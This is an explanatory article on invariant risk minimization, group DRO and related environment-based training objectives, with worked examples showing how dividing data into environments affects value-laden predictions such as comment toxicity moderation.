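# Invariant risk minimization and other environment-based objectives for value-laden prediction

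## Training environments and labels that record value judgements

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) and risk extrapolation (REx) are methods for training machine-learning models on data that has been divided into parts, for example by hospital, year, country or online forum. Ordinary training pools the data and minimizes the average error. These three methods instead train a model to behave similarly in every part, or to minimize the error in the part where it is highest. The aim is a model that also works in settings where no data has been collected.

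The usual examples come from image recognition, where people agree on what counts as a cow. But developers also train models to predict whether a comment is toxic or which of two answers is better, and those labels record someone's value judgement. Dividing such data into environments is less obviously a neutral technical step, because the division may already determine which differences between cases should not matter. It may therefore build a moral rule into a method meant to learn from examples.

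### Risk, environments and distribution shift

A model, in this setting, is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a picture or a comment, and returns a prediction of its label $y$. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ scores each prediction. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of $f$ on a distribution is its average loss over cases from that distribution, so with this simple loss the risk is just the error rate. Nobody can observe the whole distribution, and ordinary training therefore minimizes the average loss on the $n$ examples at hand:

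$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Developers test the resulting model on held-out examples, set aside at random from the same data. A good score is evidence of how the model will perform on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. When they do not, there is a *distribution shift*, and the new cases are *out-of-distribution*.

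In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate spurious correlations with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. They informally call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

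Now the photographs come from two countries, with 80% of cows standing on grass in one and 90% in the other. Those percentages come from the original example. To keep the arithmetic easy, we also assume that camels stand on sand at the same rates and that each country supplies equally many pictures of each animal. A classifier that uses only the background errs on 20% of the pictures from the first country and 10% from the second, or 15% overall. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape errs on 18% in both countries, because some animals are far away or half hidden. Between these two, ERM picks the background classifier. In a third country, where only 30% of cows stand on grass and 30% of camels on sand, the background classifier errs on 70% of the pictures, while the shape classifier still errs on 18%.

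Each country here is an *environment*, a subset of the data gathered under one condition. The risk of $f$ in environment $e$ is

$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_e}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right]$$

where $P_e$ is the distribution of cases in that environment. The chosen division of the data is a *partition*, and when a trait of the cases or the people defines the subsets they usually go by the name of *groups*. Pooling the data throws the partition away. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, but the curators of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. After that, nobody can tell which features of a digit stay the same from one writer to the next. Shuffling, they remark, is "something that we do, not something that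 Nature does for us."

"Invariant Risk Minimization" aims for a predictor with low risk in the worst member of a very large set of environments, most of which nobody has sampled. The paper includes every possible experimental condition in this set, even hypothetical ones such as switching off the Sun.

### Underspecification

If the shape classifier in the example instead errs on 15% of the pictures in each country, both classifiers have a pooled risk of 15%, and ERM gives no reason to prefer either one. Which one a developer gets then depends on accidents of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem because those predictors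 can disagree on data from other distributions.

One of their examples uses a simple epidemic model instead of a neural network. Infections depend on a transmission rate $\beta$ and on the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data, however plentiful, determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early weeks equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second.

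For neural networks D'Amour and colleagues cannot list the tied predictors, so they retrain the same model with different random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices in training such as the starting weights. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on a standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's rank on the standard test was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated one. They also fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further on a specific task) to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A hundred versions with different seeds all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations. The correlation between this reliance and the actual share of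 women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. A developer could not tell these versions apart by test accuracy alone.

Later studies found the same pattern, with some limits. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition system six times on 460 hours of audiobook speech, changing only the seed. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out audiobooks but spread over 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection, where the seed that did best on the audiobooks did worst. On speech from Black Americans, for whom the system's error rate was highest, the runs differed by 4.68 points. With 960 hours of more varied speech, the effect of the seed shrank on most measures but did not disappear, so its size depends on the training data. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation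 Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on artificial statements about the positions of cities. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other, but after fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The tiny models and synthetic data limit what can be concluded about large systems, but they also let Yang and Park trace the difference to the *representation*, the features a model computes from its input before it produces an answer.

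Underspecification and structural failure can both make models fail out of distribution, but their remedies differ. In a structural failure, as D'Amour and colleagues describe it, the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use a feature that will be missing later. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and they may have used information missing from the photographs, so the ink improved the predictions. The ink would be absent when the classifier was used. Retraining with a new seed cannot fix this, because every accurate model of those data will use the ink. The cow classifier fails structurally when shape gives the wrong label for 18% of the pictures, but it is underspecified when that figure is 15%.

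In the tied case, the two classifiers have the same average risk, but one has risks of 20% and 10% in the two countries and the other has 15% in both. This difference is visible only when the data are separated by country. It isn't a reason to prefer the second classifier unless one assumes that future countries will differ in the way these two do.

### Three kinds of value-laden label

A prediction is *value-laden* if its label records a value judgement, or if its errors distribute benefits and burdens among people. This definition covers quite different kinds of labels, and what counts as a mistake depends on the label.

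Some labels record annotators' judgements, such as that a comment is toxic, an act is wrong or one answer is better than another. An error is then a departure from what the annotators said, and the annotators may themselves be wrong. Their answers also depend on the question. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people label the same object differently when asked a factual question than when asked a normative one, which is whether the object breaks a rule that rests on those facts. A model trained on the factual answers inherits a measurement error if it is used to apply the rule. Underspecification also affects these labels. *Reward models* learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that 25 of them performed alike on familiar data and diverged on unfamiliar data. People's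 recorded preferences did not determine which scores the new answers should get.

Other labels are measured outcomes, such as a person's income or whether a released prisoner reoffended, that somebody uses to allocate something. If the record is sound, the prediction has a fact to match, but deciding how to use it requires a value judgement. A bank's error harms the applicant if it turns down someone who would have repaid, and harms the bank if it lends to someone who defaults. Repayment data cannot determine how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. Even a choice between equally accurate models can give someone a grievance. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) considers an applicant whom one such model refuses and another would accept, and who may fairly ask why the lender used the first.

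A label may also be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a concept that people dispute. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, borrow the social sciences' distinction between an unobservable construct, such as socioeconomic status, and the observable properties used to measure it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) applies the distinction to hiring. Suppose an employer wants to predict the quality of employees and uses their average salary over the past three years as the label. A model could predict salary perfectly and still be wrong about quality, and it would carry existing gender and racial pay gaps into the next round of hiring. Held-out accuracy cannot reveal this error, because the held-out labels contain it too.

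The categories overlap. Records of reoffending are partly proxies, because they usually record arrests or convictions. *Measurement as governance* classes toxicity as an unobservable construct, so an annotator's label of "toxic" is both a judgement and a proxy.

### A comment moderator

A company that runs several online forums might train a model to flag toxic comments for removal. One real dataset for this task is Civil Comments, which contains about two million comments from news sites, with human ratings of their toxicity. It counts a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) used the dataset to compare IRM with ERM. The company's model could use four features: insults in the text, mentions of a religious or racial identity, the length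 of the comment, and the forum where it appeared. The company has to decide which of these should be able to affect whether a comment is flagged.

If any language should be labelled the same way in every training environment, insults should. But Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that language which is discriminatory in most places can be part of a community's own dialect and give no offence there.

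It is harder to decide whether a model should use mentions of an identity. In Civil Comments, about 28% of the comments about Black people carry a toxic label, against about 11% of comments overall, so a model can reduce its average loss by treating the mention as evidence of toxicity. Most people would object to a moderator that removed a civil remark because it contained the word "Muslim". But forbidding the model to use the mention at all may go too far, since the same contemptuous sentence can be worse when it targets a religion than when it targets a football club. The labels are also in doubt, because Adragna and colleagues cite evidence that annotators of social-media text are biased against some of these groups. If so, part of the gap between 28% and 11% comes from the annotators.

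Adragna and colleagues concluded that their IRM model probably relied on comment length to predict the toxicity label, because length was a fairly steady predictor across the environments in their data. They add that length is clearly not a cause of toxicity, and that it would probably predict it less well on Twitter, which limits how long a comment can be.

The forum is the most awkward of the four because it may be relevant to the verdict and is also an obvious way to divide the data into environments. A remark that is acceptable on a boxing forum may be out of place on one for bereaved parents, and if so the verdict should depend on the forum. Yet Adragna and colleagues suggest using forums as environments. They point out that a mention of a racial minority may predict toxicity strongly on a white-supremacist forum and far less on a more welcoming one, so a method that compares the two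 could learn to disregard the mention. The same comparison could lead it to disregard a difference in local manners. In the example of cows and camels, "spurious" meant only that a correlation would not last. Applied to the moderator, the word is easily taken to mean that a feature ought not to count, and whether the two meanings coincide is in dispute.

The training examples alone do not settle these questions. Gomez and colleagues fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times with different seeds and kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a published model. At least two of the 35 classified the same text differently on 34% of the test texts. Adding versions can only raise that figure, so the rate at which two randomly chosen versions disagreed, about 8%, is a better guide to how a change of seed would affect one comment. Many of the texts were deliberately hard, but the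 versions disagreed even on some that human annotators had labelled unanimously. They also disagreed more often on texts that attacked LGBTQ people (about 35%) than on misogynist or misandrist ones (about 30%).

Something other than average accuracy on the pooled comments must therefore determine how the moderator treats a new case, and there are four views on what that should be. Proponents of invariance hold that the moderator should use only features whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment, which IRM tries to find. Those who want to control group risks hold that training should limit how badly the moderator does on any one group, as group DRO does, or how much its risks differ between environments, as REx does. Defenders of ordinary training hold that ERM, with good data and careful tuning, does about as well as the more elaborate objectives and makes fewer assumptions.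 The fourth view is that people who choose the environments are also choosing which differences between comments may count, and should defend that choice on moral grounds.

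## Invariant risk minimization and the case for invariance

The argument for invariance starts from the fact that pooling data hides how correlations vary between environments. In the example of cows and camels, the pooled data contain a single link between cows and grass, and collecting more pooled data will never reveal that the link differs between the two countries. Arjovsky and colleagues regard that variation as the evidence a learner most needs, because a correlation that changes among the observed environments will probably change again in the next one, whereas one that holds in all of them may well hold elsewhere. They also make the stronger claim that stable correlations are more likely to be causal. They compare this to physics, where the same equation describes a falling apple and the planets once the right variables are used, which is a reason to expect the equation to hold where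 nobody has yet looked.

### Invariant causal prediction

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the economist Trygve Haavelmo with recognizing in 1943 that causal relations are invariant. For example, if rainfall determines how far a river rises, a wet year changes the amount of rain but not how far the river rises for a given amount. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reasoned in the opposite direction, using invariance to search for causes.

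Their method takes a target $Y$, a list of candidate variables and data from several environments, and it tries every subset of the candidates. A subset passes unless a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that one regression of $Y$ on those variables fits every environment, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors. The method then reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. If $\hat S$ is the reported set, $S^*$ is the set of direct causes and the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$, then

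$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1-\alpha$$

As long as no environment intervenes on $Y$ itself, the set of true causes, $S^*$, passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, $S^*$ is one of the sets whose intersection is $\hat S$, so $\hat S$ contains only variables in $S^*$.

The drawback of this guarantee is that the method often identifies very few causes. With a single environment, the empty set passes, so the method identifies none. Adding environments can only increase the number of causes it can identify. Merging environments can only reduce that number, although it gives each test more data.

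Researchers can also split data from one source, but only by a variable that the target does not influence. A company could split comments by year or forum, since both are fixed before anybody judges the comment. Splitting them by whether a moderator later removed them would not work, because toxicity affects removal. Most removed comments would be toxic whatever their wording, so the link between insults and toxicity would differ between the removed and remaining comments even if it were stable in the full dataset.

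Trying every subset soon becomes impractical, since 30 candidate variables already have more than a billion subsets. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that even the simpler problem of deciding whether any set of variables has the same non-zero linear regression in two environments is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast general algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and many suspect that none exists. The result is about the worst case, and they also describe conditions under which their own method is fast.

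A second obstacle, which matters more for images and text, is that the method needs candidate variables that could plausibly be causes, and a single pixel is not one. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore kept the principle but no longer required a list of variables. In IRM, the model has to learn a representation whose relation to the label is stable across environments.

### An example with one cause and one effect

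Arjovsky and colleagues motivate the method with three variables. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it, as a symptom is an effect of a disease:

$$X_1 \sim N(0, s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

The second number in each bracket is a variance. The two training environments have $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. The task is to predict $Y$, and the table gives the best linear rule in each environment for each choice of inputs.

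| Inputs | Weights at $s=10$ | Weights at $s=20$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

The regression on both inputs has weights $1/(s+1)$ on $X_1$ and $s/(s+1)$ on $X_2$, so its weights depend on the environment. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments. It is also by far the least accurate, because $X_2$ is a nearly noiseless copy of the answer.

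ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives a weight of about 0.06 to $X_1$ and 0.94 to $X_2$. If something in a new environment fixes $X_2$ at one million, whatever the value of $Y$, the ERM rule predicts roughly 940,000 for every case. The rule that uses only $X_1$ has the same error as before.

Several other methods also miss the stable rule here. Minimizing the higher of the two training risks fails because, under mild conditions, the solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the two risks, and the minimizer of every such average puts a weight between 0.91 and 0.95 on $X_2$. Selecting features that have the same distribution in every environment fails because the distribution of $X_1$ changes with $s$. Even invariant causal prediction rejects $X_1$, because it requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and their variance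 is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

### From the definition to a trainable penalty

IRM asks for less than invariant causal prediction does. Split the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that $\Phi$ *elicits an invariant predictor* if one classifier is optimal on top of it in every environment at once:

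$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every environment } e$$

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, this is equivalent to a condition on averages. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$, and any value $h$ of the representation that occurs in both,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

If the representation is a toxicity score, then the share of comments scored 0.7 that annotators called toxic must be the same on every forum. High scores may still be much more common on one forum than on another. In the example above, $\Phi = X_1$ satisfies the condition because the average of $Y$ at $X_1 = h$ is $h$ in both environments, even though the variances differ.

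A representation that ignores its input can also be invariant, and it is useless. The full IRM problem therefore looks for the most accurate predictor among the invariant ones:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

This is a two-level optimization problem. Checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is allowed requires solving a separate minimization in each environment, which would be far too slow to repeat after every small change to a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical version, IRMv1, in five steps.

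"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty, so that training minimizes the sum of the risks plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. A larger $\lambda$ favors invariance over accuracy.

They then have to choose the measure. An obvious candidate is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for that environment, but it behaves badly. Take the representation $(X_1, cX_2)$, in which $c$ controls how much of $X_2$ gets through, and the classifier $(1, 0)$, which uses only $X_1$. At $s=10$ the best classifier is $(0.09,\ 0.91/c)$ for any $c$ other than zero. When $c$ is 0.01 its second weight is 91, so the distance is enormous right next to the point where it should vanish, and it shrinks as $c$ grows. Training that adjusts $c$ in small steps would move away from the right answer. The measure they adopt uses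 the normal equations, which any optimal least-squares classifier satisfies, and takes the squared gap between their two sides:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top]\, w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e) Y^e] \right\|^2$$

In the example this equals $c^2s^2$, or $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other. It is smooth and reaches zero only at $c = 0$.

In the third step, Arjovsky and colleagues fix $w$ in advance and train only $\Phi$. If both were trained, a model could bring the penalty close to zero without becoming any more invariant, because halving the representation and doubling the classifier cuts the penalty to a quarter while leaving every prediction unchanged. Fixing $w$ loses no generality, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change in the classifier.

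The fourth step is to show that the fixed classifier can be the number 1. Invariant Risk Minimization proves that, for linear models with convex risks, a predictor $v$ can be split into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if $v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0$ for every environment $e$. This condition depends only on how the risk changes as $v$ is scaled up or down, so $\Phi$ can output the prediction itself and the classifier can simply multiply it by 1.

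Finally, the gap in the normal equations is half the gradient of the squared-error risk with respect to $w$. A gradient exists for other differentiable losses too, so the same penalty can be used with them:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \Big]$$

The penalty for an environment is zero when scaling all of the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the risk there, to first order. The ERM rule from the example fails this test. Its gradient is about $+0.59$ at $s = 10$ and $-0.59$ at $s = 20$, so its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so ERM does not correct them. Among linear rules without a constant term, only the rule based on $X_1$ alone and the rule that always predicts zero have zero penalty in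 both environments. The second has twice the risk of the first, so the accuracy term rules it out.

The choice of $\lambda$ still matters greatly. The ERM rule has such low training risks that it scores better on the IRMv1 objective than the rule based on $X_1$ unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. A developer who judged models by their average accuracy in the training environments would see no reason to set $\lambda$ that high. The objective is also non-convex, so the result can depend on where training starts.

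### How many environments the method needs

Invariance across the training environments is useful only if it extends to new ones. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does for a class of linear problems. They assume that $Y$ is a linear function of some hidden features $Z_1$ plus noise, and that the noise averages zero and is independent of $Z_1$. The model sees $d$ features, which are linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and of other variables $Z_2$, and $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise in any way. It must be possible to recover $Z_1$ from the observed features by a linear map. The theorem then covers a linear representation of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent directions of the input. If it elicits an invariant predictor in more than

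$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently diverse training environments, the predictor is invariant in all environments.

Environments are "sufficiently diverse", roughly, if each new one rules out some predictors that the others did not. Almost any set of different environments qualifies in the mathematical sense, but two random halves of one dataset do not, because they have the same distribution.

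The theorem requires more than 12 environments for 20 observed features and a representation of rank 10, and more than 910 for 1,000 features and rank 100. A company applying the theorem to its forums would rarely have that many. Arjovsky and colleagues call the bound pessimistic, and in their own example two environments were enough, although the formula requires more than three. In simulations with 20 features and three environments, IRM recovered the weights of the causal variables more accurately than either ERM or invariant causal prediction.

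They could not prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations such as neural networks, and other researchers later proved that IRM can fail with such representations. On a web page for the paper, last updated in 2022, Arjovsky and colleagues concede that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem" but consider it "too early to give up."

### Colored MNIST

For a test with neural networks, Arjovsky and colleagues modified the MNIST digits so that colour would mislead an ordinary classifier. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with probability 0.25, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. They then coloured each image red or green to match the resulting label, except for a share of images that got the other colour. That share was 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and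 0.9 in the test environment.

A classifier that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, compared with at most 75% for one that uses only shape. In the test environment, the colour classifier is right 10% of the time. This is a structural failure of the kind D'Amour and colleagues described, with colour in place of the surgical ink.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
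|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Compared with ordinary training, IRM scored about 17 points lower on the training data and about 50 points higher on the test. Its only evidence that colour should be ignored was that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The greyscale model shows how much prior knowledge can help. Someone who already knew that colour was irrelevant could remove it, use ordinary training, and score six points higher than IRM on the test.

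The experiment shows that the penalty can work in a neural network, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers built in only one misleading feature, colour, and varied how strongly it was linked to the label across the training environments. They kept the link between shape and label the same everywhere, and reversed the link between colour and label in the test.

An invariant model is the worse choice when the new environment resembles the old ones. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with cows and camels again, supposing that 95% of the animals appear on their usual background in one training environment and 70% in the other. Because the percentage varies, an invariant model does not use the background. This is ideal if the percentage falls to 0% in the new environment, but anywhere above 50% the background is still informative, and leaving it out can reduce accuracy. Gu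 and colleagues propose a penalty whose strength moves the solution smoothly from the most accurate pooled predictor to the invariant one. Someone still has to choose that strength based on how much the new environment is likely to differ from the old ones.

### Demographic groups as environments

The IRM paper ends with an invented conversation between two graduate students, Eric and Irma. In a remark that applies to value-laden labels, Irma suggests that different groups of people could serve as environments. An invariant predictor would then be one for which, in her words, "the best way to treat individuals with similar relevant features is shared across groups."

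For a lender, invariance across groups would mean that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, a condition that the fairness literature calls sufficiency. IRM keeps a feature if it helps to predict the label in the same way in every group. This is a statistical test, and it does not define what makes a feature relevant. Suppose that years in a job predict repayment strongly among men and weakly among women, perhaps because more women have interrupted their careers. IRM then has a reason to discard that feature, although many people would consider a steady job a relevant fact about a borrower.

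### Whether annotations are already stable

The other remark, from Eric, weakens the case for using IRM on annotated data. He argues that when people label pictures, the picture causes the label. If the annotators are nearly unanimous and the process is the same in every environment, then the relation between input and label is already stable and ERM should do well. Irma adds that this would explain why ERM has been so successful. She expects invariance to help more where nobody creates the label from the input, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. On that view, IRM would be most useful in value-laden prediction when the target is a measured outcome such as reoffending, and toxicity labels would hardly need it.

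*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) presents this as one side of a disagreement. In the opposing view, which Irma attributes to Bernhard Schölkopf, the number the writer had in mind produced the pixels, so recognizing a handwritten digit means inferring a cause from its effect. The dispute matters less for toxicity, where the label clearly comes from someone who has read the comment. The more important question there is whether Eric's two conditions, near-unanimity and a shared process, hold.

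Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) provide evidence on the first in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in three groups of 20 with different instructions. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful. Any two of them agreed 73.9% of the time on average, when chance alone would produce about 67%. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement, was only 0.20. A second group applied a short definition of hate speech, and its kappa was 0.15. The third had detailed guidelines that spelled out one view of what counts as hateful, and its kappa was 0.78.

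Annotators can therefore agree almost unanimously on a contested question, but in this experiment they did so only after someone had settled much of it in writing. Röttger and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people can challenge a written rule. They also accept that guidelines leave gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgement.

Eric mentions using several annotators for each item as another way to make labels more certain. Voting reduces random error, but it does not help if the annotators in two environments come from populations with different values, and it can make the difference between their labels larger. Suppose that 60% of one population and 40% of another find a certain comment toxic. A single annotator from each would often give the same answer, but two large panels, each deciding by majority, would almost always give opposite ones.

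Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) report in *Annotators with Attitudes* that populations do differ in this way. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly people endorsed statements from a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Conservatives also found these posts less racist than liberals did (−0.44). A second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, also linked racist beliefs to lower ratings, though it found fewer significant associations. Fifteen hand-picked posts are a narrow basis for estimating the size of these effects, and Black and white annotators on average both found the anti-Black posts clearly offensive. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that a comment gets the same label whoever reads it.

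If the annotators differ between environments, ERM loses the stability that Eric counted on, and IRM's assumptions can fail too. Bühlmann's conditions for linking invariance to causes require that the environment does not act directly on $Y$ and does not change how $Y$ depends on $X$. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise allow only environments that leave the average of $Y$ given its causes unchanged. A change of annotators can violate all of these conditions because it changes how a comment becomes a label. Suppose two groups of annotators rate the same comments and one group flags more of them. No invariant predictor can exist in this case. Any representation has the same distribution in both environments because the comments are the same. If the average label were also equal at every value of the representation, the two groups would flag the same share overall, which they don't.

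IRMv1 would still return a model, because it only penalizes departures from invariance, and the model would tend to rely less on features the two groups judge differently. Sap and colleagues found that conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than others did, and posts in African American English as more toxic. With liberal and conservative annotators as the two environments, the penalty therefore pushes the model to discount both the dialect and the racist content, for the same statistical reason. Most people who run a forum would want it to ignore the dialect, but far fewer would want it to overlook the racism.

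## Worst-group training, risk extrapolation and the case for controlling group risks

A predictor can be invariant in IRM's sense and still be much less accurate for some groups than for others. In the example with one cause and one effect, the rule based on $X_1$ alone is invariant, yet its mean squared error is twice as high in one environment as in the other. People who want to control group risks think a model should be judged by how its errors are distributed across groups, and that training should act on those errors directly.

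Their first argument is that averages hide unequal treatment. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, simulate a majority and a minority for whom different rules separate the positive cases from the negative ones. ERM classifies 97% of the majority correctly and 58% of the minority. Training for the worst-off group raises the minority's accuracy by 24 points, to 82%, and lowers the majority's by 14, to 83%, so overall accuracy falls whenever the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population. Anyone who prefers the second classifier in that case must care about something besides average accuracy.

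The other arguments are about prediction. Słowik and Bottou describe how people whose accent a voice assistant handles badly may stop using it, which leaves even less of their speech for the next round of training. The mix of groups can also change for other reasons, as when a small forum grows. If the cases within each group stay the same, the average risk under any mix cannot exceed the highest group risk, so keeping the highest group risk low protects against every such change.

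### The worst-group objective

Group DRO minimizes the highest risk among the groups:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f)$$

Distributionally robust optimization means choosing a set of possible distributions and minimizing the risk under the worst of them. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses the set of all mixtures of the groups. A mixture gives each group a non-negative weight $q_g$, with the weights summing to 1, and its risk is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g R_g(f)$. That average is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the worst mixture and the worst group give the same objective.

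The table shows an invented choice between three predictors for three groups of equal size.

| Predictor | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average risk | Highest risk | Variance of risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.00056 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

ERM picks A, which has the lowest average risk. Group DRO picks B, which, compared with A, lowers the third group's risk by 0.10 and raises each other group's risk by 0.15.

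Computing every group's risk after each small change to a neural network would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group. The weights start out equal, and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a group at random, with every group equally likely, then draw an example from it and compute the model's loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights move.
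3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the model's parameters to reduce $\ell$, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Suppose the model stays fixed at predictor A, and each round updates every group's weight once using its risk, with $\eta_q = 1$. The weights are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 after one round, and 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91 after ten. In real training the model changes too, but the third group's weight still grows relative to the others as long as its loss is the highest.

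An earlier algorithm picked out the single worst group at every iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm changes the group weights gradually, which lets them prove that, for convex losses, the expected gap between the model's worst-group risk and the lowest achievable one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. They have no such proof for neural networks. The algorithm requires a group label for each training example, but the finished model does not need one for a new case.

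### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can often fit all of its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training risk is then close to zero, so the highest risk is as low as the average and group DRO has little effect. In step 2, each weight is multiplied by roughly $\exp(0) = 1$. The model may still do badly on new members of a rare group, because it has memorized the few training examples from that group and relies on a shortcut for every other example.

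Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on three datasets, each with a known shortcut. Waterbirds consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA the task is to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, and blond men are rare. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions. Each group combines a label with a value of the misleading attribute. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

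| Dataset | ERM, standard training | Group DRO, standard training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

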